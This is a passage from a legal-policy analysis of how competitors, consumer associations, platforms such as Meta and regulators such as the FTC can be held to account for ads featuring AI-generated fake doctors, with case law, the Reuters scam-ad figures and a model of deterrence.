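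Zealthy's statements about "FDA-approved" medicines could reasonably refer to Novo's own drugs, which Zealthy also offered. The statements were therefore not literally false, so Novo had to give facts showing that customers were confused or that Zealthy had set out to deceive them, and it gave none. Zealthy had also said that medicines with semaglutide produced an average weight loss of 15–20%. Novo objected that nobody had tested the compounded version, but a competitor must show that a claim is false, not merely that it lacks evidence. Zealthy had also said that its replacement "works just the same", but Novo did not allege that it worked differently.

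The FTC can rely on a seller's lack of evidence, but a competitor that sues has to pay for research that proves the claim wrong. An invented doctor is easier to challenge, because searching the medical registers costs far less than running a clinical trial.

Parts of the decision favored Novo. Carter wrote that he would have been inclined to presume harm to Novo because Zealthy compared the products directly. He also found that federal drug law did not block the claim about FDA approval, and he gave Novo until 1 September to file a better complaint. A customer survey and laboratory tests would have addressed most of the gaps. Humann may not benefit from the same presumption, which applies when the false ad also implicates the competitor in some way, so ads that only praise Rosabella might not be enough.

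Other courts have disagreed about how much harm a drug company must show. In January 2026, a judge in New Jersey let Novo proceed against another seller because Novo had alleged customer confusion and damage to its reputation (Bloomberg Law, *Ozempic Maker Advances False Ad Suit Against Compound Pharmacy*, 2026). Two months later, a judge in Ohio dismissed a similar case because Novo had failed to show any injury (Mealey's, *Judge Finds Novo Nordisk Lacks Standing In Suit Against Telehealth Company*, 2026). Eli Lilly lost its first attempt against Mochi in October 2025 but was allowed to proceed with its advertising claims in April 2026 (Tushnet, *compounding pharmacies lose a round with Lilly on personalized medicine*, 2026).

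Competitors also sue for their own reasons. Novo and Lilly want to protect expensive drugs from cheaper versions, and a victory would not refund anyone who bought the cheaper ones. An order to stop a false ad still protects future buyers, but courts do not always grant one. In October 2026, a judge refused to temporarily block Lilly's ads claiming that its drugs were more powerful than Novo's, according to Claims Journal's *Novo Nordisk Loses Court Ruling Over Eli Lilly Obesity Drug Ads* (2026).

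### Collective actions in the European Union

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, relies on organisations rather than individual buyers and their lawyers to bring collective lawsuits. Each member state designates "qualified entities", usually consumer associations, that can sue a trader for breaking EU consumer law. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be non-profit, have publicly worked to protect consumers for at least a year, and be independent of businesses with an interest in the case. The directive also covers breaches of the AI Act, so an association could sue over a missing AI label as well as a misleading claim.

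An association can ask a court to stop an ad without proving that any consumer lost money or that the trader meant to deceive. It can therefore act against an ad featuring a fake doctor before any buyers come forward. The association can also seek refunds, repairs or compensation. Member states decide whether consumers must opt in to such a case or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. Germany requires consumers to register, while the Netherlands generally includes Dutch residents automatically.

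Having many variants of an ad also causes problems when an association seeks money, because German law requires the consumers' claims to be essentially alike and a seller could again argue that its customers saw different ads. An action that seeks only to stop the ads largely avoids this question.

Early cases have mostly concerned large companies and standard contracts. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Vodafone in 2023 over price increases, and more than 100,000 customers registered to take part. The case involved one company, one kind of increase and a customer list. No qualified entity appears to have brought an action over an AI-generated person in an ad.

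Money is a likely reason. The losing side generally pays the winner's costs, so suing is financially risky for an association. Outside investors may fund a case if national law allows it, but they may not control the case or fund one against their own competitor. Humann, for example, could not pay a European association to sue Ambrosia for refunds. Germany also bars a refund action if the funder is promised more than 10% of the proceeds. If 100,000 Germans had each bought a €60 bottle and 5,000 of them registered, full refunds would come to €300,000 and the funder could receive at most €30,000, which might not pay for an expert to test the capsules.

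## Holding advertising platforms liable

A buyer who wins against a capsule seller may find the seller has no money left. The platform that carried the ad is easier to find and can pay. Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, roughly 98% of it from advertising, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. Meta also has records of who bought each ad, and an order to change its ad review could affect thousands of sellers at once. But American law protects platforms from most claims about other people's ads. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have given platforms specific duties, several of which have not yet taken effect.

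### What Section 230 blocks

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law makes no exception for paid ads. If a woman buys useless capsules because of a Facebook ad featuring an invented cardiologist, she might sue Meta for approving the ad, leaving it up or showing it to people with sore joints. Each claim would treat Meta as the publisher of the seller's message, so each would normally fail.

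Courts have applied Section 230 to ads for ordinary products. Goldman, in *Section 230 Applies to Scammy Ads*, describes a coin collector who bought counterfeits through Facebook ads and argued that the company lacked adequate safeguards. The judge treated this as a complaint about Facebook's editorial functions. In June 2026 a federal judge in Baltimore dismissed a case over fraudulent property ads on the same basis, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Section 230 can also block state-law claims that governments bring, but not federal prosecutions.

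A platform loses this protection if it is partly responsible for creating or developing the content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asks whether the platform "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. The test comes from a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory answers but was still protected for what users wrote in an open comments box. Under this test, a platform that corrects the spelling in a false ad keeps its protection, because the spelling is not what makes the ad illegal.

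### When the platform's AI writes the ad

Meta offers advertisers tools that design and write ads, so courts now have to decide whose content those ads are. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, sued the company over cryptocurrency ads that used his likeness. In June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss *Forrest v. Meta* because Forrest had alleged that Meta's tools affected the ads' content, which left a factual dispute over whether the tools had helped make the ads illegal. The case has moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

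On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, another judge in the same federal district, reached opposite results in two similar cases. In both, scammers allegedly used ads or WhatsApp groups to pose as well-known or licensed financial experts and persuade people to buy a Chinese penny stock. Their associates then sold their shares, and the price collapsed. The claimants in *Bouck v. Meta* were investors who say they lost more than $300 million. Those in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whose identities the scammers had used.

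The *Bouck* investors alleged that Meta's tools had helped make the ads. Tushnet describes three of these tools in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*. Flexible Format selects images and a layout. Dynamic Creative combines an advertiser's pictures, text and sound into different versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to produce new text and images. When a Reuters journalist asked it for an ad about making 10% a week, the tool added a line about ending life "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". Judge Seeborg reasoned that Meta had written that line because the journalist had not. He let claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment proceed.

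The *Suddeth* complaint alleged that scammers uploaded the false material and Meta's software amplified it. Judge Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* that Meta's alleged role was only facilitation. He reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' likenesses and that Meta's delivery tools worked the same way for honest ads.

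The two results depended on what the lawyers alleged, and Meta's conduct may not have differed. Section 230 is a defence that Meta has to prove, so at this early stage a complaint needs only facts that show a real dispute about who created the ad. The *Suddeth* claimants later dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp groups, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*. At a hearing in August, apparently in this case, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports. He does not appear to have ruled since.

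The table applies this reasoning to ads with an invented cardiologist. No court has yet decided such a case.

| How Meta was involved | Closest case | Would Section 230 protect Meta? |
|---|---|---|
| It ran a finished video that the seller had made with another company's AI | *Suddeth* | Probably |
| Its software showed that video mainly to older people | *Suddeth* | Probably |
| Its AI brightened the background | *Roommates.com* | Probably, because the background misleads nobody |
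| Its tools combined the seller's false caption with a picture of a hospital | *Forrest* | Uncertain |
| Its AI added "clinically proven to rebuild cartilage", which the seller had not written | *Bouck* | Probably not |

Harry Chang made his video with Google's and HeyGen's tools before posting it on TikTok, so a buyer who sued TikTok over it would have a weak case, as in the first row. Sellers who upload finished videos may account for many of the most convincing fake doctors, and *Bouck* is little help against them.

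Even where Section 230 does not protect a platform, a claimant must prove that the platform broke the law. Aiding and abetting fraud requires knowledge of the particular fraud. Meta argued that it knew only that scams were common on its platforms. Seeborg agreed that this would ordinarily not be enough, but he called these ads "facially ridiculous" because they showed a senior Bank of America executive offering free tips and daily returns of 30% to 40%. He thought a jury could infer that Meta had recognised the fraud when its review system checked the ads. Meta replied that software checks the ads, but he did not accept that excuse.

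By that reasoning, an ad from "Professor Albust Dongledore" might be enough to show knowledge, but one from "Dr. Robert Whitworth" probably would not. Tushnet objects that the ruling penalises Meta for reviewing ads automatically rather than not at all. Goldman argues in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge dealt too quickly with the question of when a machine "knows" something. These objections are serious because a platform should not benefit from looking less carefully. A specific complaint that Meta received and ignored would be much better evidence of knowledge than a routine scan.

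A platform's knowledge may matter less if a court treats the platform as the ad's creator. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, note that false-advertising claims under the Lanham Act do not require intent. A competitor such as Humann could then try to sue a platform directly over a false sentence that the platform's AI wrote.

The same lawyers argue that a generative tool should count as neutral because it works the same way for honest and dishonest users. That argument is persuasive when the tool rearranges what a seller wrote, but less so when it adds a factual claim of its own, since Section 230 protects platforms only for information provided by "another". But the *Bouck* ruling does not bind other courts, and Goldman told American Banker that he considers it and *Forrest* outliers.

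### Why the *Bouck* investors still lost

Three months later, the investors' success in overcoming Meta's Section 230 defense helped Meta get their case dismissed. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA) of 1998 stops people from using state law to bring large class actions over securities fraud. Congress passed it because lawyers were avoiding strict federal rules by suing under state law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) lists five conditions for SLUSA to apply: the suit must be (1) a covered class action (2) based on state law (3) alleging a misrepresentation or other deception (4) in connection with buying or selling (5) a covered security.

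The investors disputed only the connection between the ads and their stock purchases, arguing that the ads had led them to join WhatsApp groups and had never mentioned the stock. Seeborg replied on 11 June that the false endorsements either mattered to the purchases, in which case SLUSA applied, or did not, in which case Meta had not caused the losses. He dismissed the case but left the investors free to sue under federal securities law. Goldman doubts they will, because such claims are hard to plead and even harder to bring against Facebook.

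On 17 July a different judge followed this reasoning in *Daigneau* and *Irving*, two cases about other penny stocks. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* puts the investors' losses at nearly $30 million. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reports that investors in two related cases, apparently these, have appealed.

SLUSA would not stop a case about capsules or weight-loss drugs, because neither is a security. Meta would not have this defence if buyers alleged that the fake cardiologist persuaded them to buy. They would still need evidence that Meta's tools had written something false, and a class would face the usual problem that its members saw different ads.

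In another case, the Ninth Circuit held on 10 August 2026 that it could not hear Meta's immediate appeal from a decision denying it Section 230 protection (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026). A platform that loses on Section 230 early in a case now generally has to go through discovery before it can appeal, which gives it a reason to settle.

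### Meta's promises to its users

A platform's promises can also be enforceable as a contract. Christopher Calise ordered a car-engine kit through a Facebook ad, and it never arrived. Anastasia Groschen ordered a children's activity board and received a small puzzle. They sued Meta in 2021. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked their other claims but not their contract claims, because Meta's duty to keep a promise it had made did not depend on its role as a publisher.

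Judges disagree about whether Meta made such a promise. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White found that it had (Courthouse News, *Meta remains on the hook in false advertising suit*, 2025). Meta had stated in its terms that it "will take appropriate action" if it learns of harmful conduct, and in its community standards that it removes content that defrauds people. Six months later Seeborg rejected the contract claims in *Bouck* and *Suddeth*. He read the terms as imposing duties on advertisers, reserving Meta's right to reject ads, and describing user protection only as an aim.

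The judges disagree about what such wording means, though they may also have seen different wording. White treated a statement that Meta removes fraudulent content as a commitment. Seeborg relied on an earlier decision that had called similar statements a "general monitoring policy". NetChoice (2025), a trade group for internet companies, used this kind of disagreement to argue for an early appeal, and in January 2026 White's court authorised Meta to seek one.

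In the appeal, Meta also relies on a clause that disclaims responsibility for what other people do on Facebook. Tech Justice Law (2026) replies, in a brief that several consumer groups joined, that the clause doesn't cover Meta's failure to keep its own promise, only other people's conduct. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims* that the users filed their arguments in July. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided the case.

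The contract theory would suit supplement ads because it applies to any product, regardless of who made the ad. But Meta promised to act only after learning of a problem. If a buyer reports the fake cardiologist on Monday and Meta leaves the ad up, someone who buys the capsules on Friday has a much better claim than the first buyer, who paid before reporting the ad. Meta can also rewrite its terms, so a victory for Calise might protect past buyers more than future ones.

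### What the Reuters documents show

In late 2025 Reuters published a series of reports based on Meta's internal documents, and most of the newer lawsuits rely on them. Tech Justice Law's brief summarises the main figures:

- Meta projected that scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods would bring in more than 10% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.
- It estimated that users saw about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that ads in this category earned about $7 billion a year.
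- Its safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.
- In early 2025 managers barred the team that vetted advertisers from taking action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million on the $90 billion that Meta earned in the first half of the year.

Meta told Reuters that the 10% estimate was rough and too inclusive, and that the documents gave a selective picture. When the U.S. Virgin Islands announced its lawsuit, it wrongly applied the $16 billion to 2025 and to fraudulent ads alone. The consumer groups calculate that the 134 million scam ads Meta removed in 2025 were less than 1% of the total. That number isn't comparable with the 15 billion a day, which counts how often people saw the ads, because one ad can appear thousands of times. The figures also don't show how much money came from ads for real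 products that featured invented doctors.

The most damaging detail is that Meta blocked advertisers only if it was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, according to Reuters. Below that threshold, suspected scammers could keep advertising but had to pay more. If Meta's software correctly gave each of 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 900 of them would be running scams. Blocking them all would hurt about 100 honest businesses, but Meta could have held all 1,000 advertisers' ads until a person had checked them. The higher price may have driven some scammers away, but Meta earned more from each one that stayed.

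Meta also treated large advertisers more leniently, according to the same brief. It could ban a small advertiser after eight confirmed strikes for promoting financial fraud, while some of its largest advertisers accumulated more than 500. These documents are evidence that Meta knew about the problem in general, but not that it knew about a particular fake cardiologist. They therefore help a government that accuses Meta of misleading the public more than they help an individual buyer.

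### Suits by governments and a consumer group

Two governments and the Consumer Federation of America have sued Meta over scam ads in local courts.

| Claimant | Filed | Legal basis | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Virgin Islands | December 2025 | The territory's consumer-protection laws | No ruling on the scam claims announced |
| Consumer Federation of America | April 2026, in Washington, D.C. | Misleading consumers about safety | Meta asked the court to dismiss the case in June |
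| Santa Clara County, California | May 2026 | California's laws on false advertising and unfair business practices | No ruling announced |

The U.S. Virgin Islands accuses Meta of letting fraudsters use its data and algorithms to target the most vulnerable users. The lawsuit seeks civil penalties, Meta's improper profits and an order to stop the practices, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*. The suit also covers harm to children.

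Santa Clara County sued Meta over scam ads on behalf of all Californians. It wants restitution, civil penalties and a court order, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Santa Clara County Counsel (2026) alleges that the ads defraud older people and families and make it harder for honest small businesses to reach customers. The county also alleges that Meta helps create, optimise and target scam ads and deceives the public about its efforts to prevent them, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘A battle worth fighting’* (2026).

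The two allegations offer different ways around Section 230. The allegation about creating ads follows *Bouck*. SLUSA should not block it, because the county is not bringing a class action and scam ads sell many things besides shares. The allegation about deceiving the public should in principle be safer, because it concerns statements Meta made itself.

Courts have not always agreed. In *Suddeth*, Seeborg held that Section 230 blocked claims about Meta's "misrepresentations and omissions about platform safety" because they would have required Meta to warn users about other people's content. In September 2026, another federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. A claim is more likely to succeed if it challenges a specific false statement, such as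 that Meta removes every advertiser it identifies as a scammer, rather than a general assurance of safety.

Winters (2026), in *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit*, written for the Consumer Federation, reports that Meta relies on Section 230 and on its terms of service, which it says prevent the group from suing in the court where it filed. Meta also cites a term that makes "no guarantees" that its products will always be safe. That disclaimer is a reasonable answer to a claim that Meta promised perfect safety, but a poor one to the allegation that Meta knowingly accepted money from likely scammers while telling the public that it was fighting them.

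### The attorneys general's requests

The letter about AI weight-loss ads that included the 208-pound ad came from 35 attorneys general. Besides stricter enforcement of its existing rules, the state attorneys general asked Meta to:

- allow prescription-drug ads in the United States only for FDA-approved drugs;
- require weight-loss promotions to disclose risks and side effects clearly;
- ban AI-generated spokespeople, testimonials and before-and-after images from ads for weight-loss drugs;
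- label AI-generated content more prominently and improve its tools for finding unlabelled content;
- direct people who search for these products to reliable health information;
- stop its algorithms from trapping people in a stream of weight-loss promotion.

The first request would probably be the easiest to enforce, because Meta could compare the advertised drug with the FDA's list without having to decide whether a face was real. Granting it would remove most ads for compounded drugs, including honest ones. The ban on AI content is narrower, but it depends on detection tools that make mistakes, and a seller could avoid it by hiring an actor.

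Meta does not appear to have publicly accepted the requests, and the coalition does not appear to have sued over these ads. In its letter, the coalition had criticised several Medvi ads, including one that promised "no side effects". Less than four months later, a journalist found thousands of Medvi ads on Meta's platforms, many with apparently fictional doctors. Meta may have removed other ads, so this does not prove that it ignored the letter, but any changes it made did not prevent a large campaign of the kind the officials had described.

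### Platform duties in Europe and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. It protects a platform from liability for other people's content if the platform does not know the content is illegal, or acts quickly once it does. A notice can establish that knowledge if it is detailed enough for a careful platform to see that the content is illegal without close legal analysis. Someone who reports an ad featuring an invented cardiologist should therefore attach a search of the medical register showing no such doctor and name the law the ad breaks.

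The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including their advertising systems. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But the Act does not require platforms to monitor everything they carry, and buyers would not get their money back from a fine.

EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules that put some of the cost of fraud on platforms. A bank that refunds a customer after certain kinds of fraud will be able to recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Advertisers of financial services will also have to show the largest platforms that they are authorised. Because of a long transition period, these duties are unlikely to apply before late 2027. The rules would rarely help someone who willingly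 paid for capsules and received them.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 will require the largest social networks and search engines to use proportionate systems to prevent people from seeing fraudulent paid ads, and to remove such ads quickly once they know about them. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These advertising duties depend on a code of practice and are not expected to apply before 2027. Fraud victims have also brought a group action against Meta in Britain. Their lawyers put the average loss at £63,000, according to American Banker.

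Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with penalties of around A$50 million or more for serious failures. The duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it. The government planned to phase in the detailed requirements after mid-2026, with much of the system starting in 2027.

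| Law | When the duties apply | Would they cover an invented cardiologist selling real capsules? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Already in force | Yes, once the platform knows the ad is illegal |
| EU payment rules | Unlikely before late 2027 | Probably not |
| UK Online Safety Act, fraudulent ads | Not expected before 2027 | Probably, if the seller's conduct amounts to criminal fraud |
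| Australian Scams Prevention Framework | In stages, mostly from 2027 | Uncertain, because the law is aimed at scams |

The Digital Services Act is therefore currently the most useful of the four for this kind of ad. The other three deal mainly with people who steal money, and a seller who delivers a real product can argue that the ad falls under ordinary consumer law.

### Checking who the advertisers are

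Many proposals would require a platform to confirm an advertiser's identity before running its ads. Tech Justice Law cites a June 2026 audit in which the watchdog Check My Ads found that Meta, unlike other platforms, lets a business start advertising without proving its identity or having its website or email address checked. Check My Ads also joined the brief against Meta. The audit compares the platforms' requirements but does not measure how many scams each requirement prevents.

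There is some evidence that checking advertisers reduces scam advertising where it is introduced. In 2021, Google began requiring financial advertisers in Britain to show that the financial regulator had authorised them, and it later reported a pronounced fall in complaints about financial-scam ads. Taiwan passed a law in 2024 that requires platforms to verify advertisers. Reuters reported that scam ads there fell afterwards, according to Meta's documents, but that ads blocked in Taiwan could still run in other countries. Both results come from the platforms themselves, and neither shows how many scammers moved elsewhere. A check in one country may therefore protect its residents well but do much less to reduce fraud worldwide.

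Outsiders struggle to measure the effect of verification because they depend on data that platforms control. According to Reuters' account of the documents, Meta found out what Japanese regulators were searching for in its ad library and removed fraudulent ads from the results, which made the problem look smaller. It then added the method to a global "playbook" for delaying verification requirements. A fall in scam ads in a public library is therefore weak evidence that verification works. Banks' reports about where their customers' losses began would be harder for a platform to influence.

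Verification would probably work better against hidden sellers than against fake doctors in general. It could have revealed who was using the Facebook page of a supposed doctor with an Angolan phone number. But an easily found company like Kilo could pass an identity check and still advertise with "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman". A dishonest seller can also rent a verified account or advertise through an agency, and checking the agency's identity would not reveal whose product it was selling. Meta reportedly paid eleven large Chinese agencies a commission of about 10% to bring in advertisers, and let ads from the top agencies keep running after its software had flagged them.

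The British financial check was stronger than a simple identity check because Google could compare each advertiser with an official list of authorised firms. A platform could do something similar for health ads by asking for the name and licence number of any doctor shown and confirming the endorsement with the doctor. This would slow honest advertisers and require platforms to work with many national and state registers, but it would block ads featuring an invented cardiologist even when the seller was a real company.

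## Enforcing against small and fast-moving firms

A platform that checks a doctor's licence can stop a false ad before anyone sees it. Once the ad is running, an authority has to catch a seller that may have two employees, several company names and little money. These sellers often pay almost nothing, mainly because authorities sue late, after the owners have spent the money.

### How long cases take

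Growth Cave, Air AI and Click Profit were small American firms that used online ads to sell business opportunities. Their court records show how long the FTC took to act and how much it could recover, though none of the three cases concerns a fake doctor. The table also includes two health-marketing cases, the FDA's letter about medvi.io and the ASA's ruling on hormone ads. The starting dates for Growth Cave and Air AI are those the FTC alleged.

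| Case | First known marketing | First known complaint | First public action | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth Cave | 2020 | Lawsuits by buyers, before the FTC sued | 10 February 2025 | 23 January 2026, for one of two chief executives |
| Air AI | February 2023 | Refund requests, by August 2024 | 25 August 2025 | Proposed on 24 March 2026 |
| Click Profit | Before March 2025 | Before March 2025 | March 2025 | 26 August 2025, for one of four owners |
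| medvi.io | December 2025 | Not known | 20 February 2026 | None |
| UK hormone ads | January 2026 | Not known | 26 August 2026 | The same ruling |

Most of the delay came before the FTC went to court. Growth Cave had been selling for at least four years when the agency sued. A judge froze its assets three days later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2026), and the case against one chief executive ended within a year. Air AI had been selling for 30 months when the FTC sued, and its owners had signed a settlement by early February 2026, according to the FTC's *Unopposed Motion to Enter Into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026).

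Unhappy buyers had sued Growth Cave before the FTC acted, and Air AI was putting off customers who wanted refunds a year before the agency stepped in. But investigators still have to interview buyers, trace bank accounts and prepare evidence for a judge, and they may have been doing this for much of that time.

Ads change much faster. Their typical lifetime is hard to measure, partly because Meta's US ad library drops ordinary ads once they stop running. If each campaign lasted six weeks, Air AI could have run more than 20 in a row before the FTC sued. Even the FDA's letter, the quickest action in the table, came at least seven weeks after the agency looked at medvi.io. The table also leaves out sellers that disappeared before any authority noticed them, so the real record is probably worse.

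A buyer who waits for an authority to act therefore has a poor chance of recovering money. The FTC told the Senate in April 2026 that victims have a better chance if they report a scam early, especially within two or three days. When older callers report significant fraud, the FTC now connects them directly to a Justice Department hotline, which assigns them a case manager.

### The FTC's staff and budget

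Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million and approved 1,100 staff for fiscal year 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). That money also pays for the agency's work on mergers and monopolies. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC requests 1,183 staff, 583 of them for consumer protection, and a consumer-protection budget of about $214 million. If the same share of the 1,100 worked on consumer protection, about 540 people would police deceptive practices across most of the American economy. Kilo's marketing budget alone was about as large as the FTC's consumer-protection budget.

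In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC proposed cutting its consumer-protection staff from 583 to 551.

In fiscal year 2025 the FTC returned nearly $318 million to consumers, well over what it spent protecting them. Seeking a high return gives the agency a reason to prefer large defendants. Amazon agreed to refund $1.5 billion in one settlement, while three FTC lawyers spent almost a year in court with Growth Cave. A case against a supplement seller with $300,000 left could take nearly as much work and recover far less for consumers.

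### When a penalty deters

A seller who cares only about money will obey the law if

p × C > G

where p is the chance that an authority makes the seller pay, C is the amount it can collect, and G is the profit from breaking the law. C cannot be more than the court orders, and it also cannot be more than the seller has.

Suppose a seller earns $500,000 from a fake-doctor campaign and has a one-in-five chance of having to pay. To make such campaigns unprofitable on average, the authority would need to collect more than $2.5 million from each seller it caught. If this seller has only $300,000 left, the authority can collect no more from a $30 million order than from a $3 million one.

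Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a mathematical model of accidents to predict how such defendants behave. In the model, someone with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000. As a result, people with few assets take too little care and take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

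Suppose that checking the evidence for a health claim costs $7,000 and cuts the chance of $100,000 in harm from 30% to 10%. The check is worthwhile because it prevents $20,000 of expected harm. But a seller with only $30,000 can't pay more than that, so the check would reduce its expected payments by only $6,000, and it will skip the check.

Shavell found that this problem is smaller when a careful person owes nothing. The seller in the example would then compare the $7,000 cost of checking with the full $9,000 it expects to pay if it does not check, so it would check. Some of the FTC's powers work roughly this way, because the agency must prove knowledge or dishonesty to win certain kinds of payment. A seller who honestly checks its evidence can therefore avoid those payments. This helps with careless sellers, but not with a seller who knows that its cardiologist does not exist.

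### Higher fines, faster action or an early freeze

Suppose a company uses an invented doctor to sell joint pills. It takes in $300,000 a month, of which $100,000 is profit, and it will run the campaign for 24 months unless someone stops it. There is a 25% chance that an authority will sue, but only at the end of the 24 months. On the day of the lawsuit, the company still has a quarter of its total profit. Unless a judge freezes the money, only a twentieth of the total profit remains by the final order, which requires the company to refund all its revenue.

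| Change | Collected if the authority sues | Buyers' loss after refunds if it sues | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $7.08 million | $2.37 million |
| The court orders twice as much | $120,000 | $7.08 million | $2.37 million |
| A judge freezes the money on the first day | $600,000 | $6.6 million | $2.25 million |
| The authority sues after six months | $30,000 | $1.77 million | $1.94 million |
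| It sues after six months and gets a freeze | $150,000 | $1.65 million | $1.91 million |

Doubling the order has no effect. Suing after six months helps most, even though the authority collects less, because people who would have bought over the next 18 months keep their money. The freeze reduces the seller's expected profit by about as much as suing five months earlier would.

The ranking depends partly on how the owner handles money. If the seller kept all its profit in the bank until the lawsuit and then tried to move it, a freeze would preserve $2.4 million. The seller's expected profit would fall to $1.8 million, so a freeze would deter it more than faster action would. Buyers as a group would still lose less with faster action.

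In every row, breaking the law remains profitable even if punishment is certain, because the company risks only part of what the campaign earned. To deter the owner, an authority has to be able to take something the owner had before the campaign. Suppose the owner has a $1 million house that a court can take. Even with a freeze and a lawsuit after six months, the chance of being caught would have to be above about 81% for the campaign to lose money on average. An owner who fears prison or wants to stay in the industry may be much easier to deter.

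### What courts order and what sellers pay

All three business-opportunity cases ended with large judgments that the defendants do not have to pay in full.

| Case | Judgment | What the defendants had to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Air AI | $18 million | $50,000 |
| Growth Cave | $48.6 million | A house, investments and cars, plus $78,000 from a manager and a related company |
| Click Profit | $13.6 million for three owners and $7.3 million for the fourth, with their companies | Cash, real estate and personal property |

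The FTC announced that Air AI's owners will pay $50,000 of a proposed judgment of about $18 million. The company charged $15,000 to $30,000 for its basic package, so the payment would not fully refund four buyers.

Growth Cave's buyers should get more money back, because the FTC valued the assets that the company's chief executives must sell at millions of dollars. The assets include a multimillion-dollar house, a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari, and the amount buyers receive depends on what they sell for. One chief executive may keep $100,000 from an investment account.

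The defendants in the Click Profit case gave up several Florida properties, a 2021 Ferrari and expensive watches, according to PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case*. But one owner, William Holton, had few assets to surrender. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) made him liable for $13,625,783 but required him to pay only $15,000, surrender a 2020 pickup truck and give up his interest in the companies' assets. The owners' judgments overlap, so adding them together would overstate what buyers were owed.

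A suspended judgment can still become payable. Holton had to give the FTC a sworn financial statement, which he later revised, and three other sets of records. If a court finds that he hid an important asset or misstated its value, he will owe the rest immediately, with interest. The order also makes the debt hard to escape through bankruptcy, but it does not lift the suspension if he becomes rich later. An owner who honestly reports having spent everything is therefore in a better position than one who saved.

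The FTC would gain little by refusing such settlements, since a trial costs money and does not increase what a poor defendant can pay. But the judgments mislead the public when a headline reports $18 million and buyers share $50,000.

### New names, foreign addresses and missing money

Growth Cave announced a "rebrand" in March 2024 and began selling a supposed AI program called PassiveApps. The FTC alleged that it reused the old program's testimonials to advertise the new one. Click Profit operated through eight companies registered in Florida, Delaware, Massachusetts and Wyoming, and the FTC lists several trade names they shared. A seller can distance itself from bad reviews by changing its name, which costs almost nothing, but reused testimonials and shared bank accounts help investigators connect the companies.

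Air AI's structure was similar. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleged that six companies shared an address in a co-working space and moved more than $23.6 million between their accounts. That is more than the roughly $19 million they allegedly took from buyers, presumably because the same money was counted each time it moved. The FTC was able to sue all six as a common enterprise, but investigators had more accounts to trace.

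It is harder to collect money from foreign sellers. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share evidence with foreign authorities, but courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. An American authority may do better to pursue money that is still in the United States. For example, Harry Chang lives in New Zealand but earns his commission through TikTok Shop. A court order requiring TikTok to hold his unpaid commissions could reach money that a judgment against him might not.

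A seller can also gain time by blaming an affiliate, and even a false explanation can help while the seller is still taking orders. Medvi blamed an affiliate almost seven weeks after the FDA wrote its letter about medvi.io.

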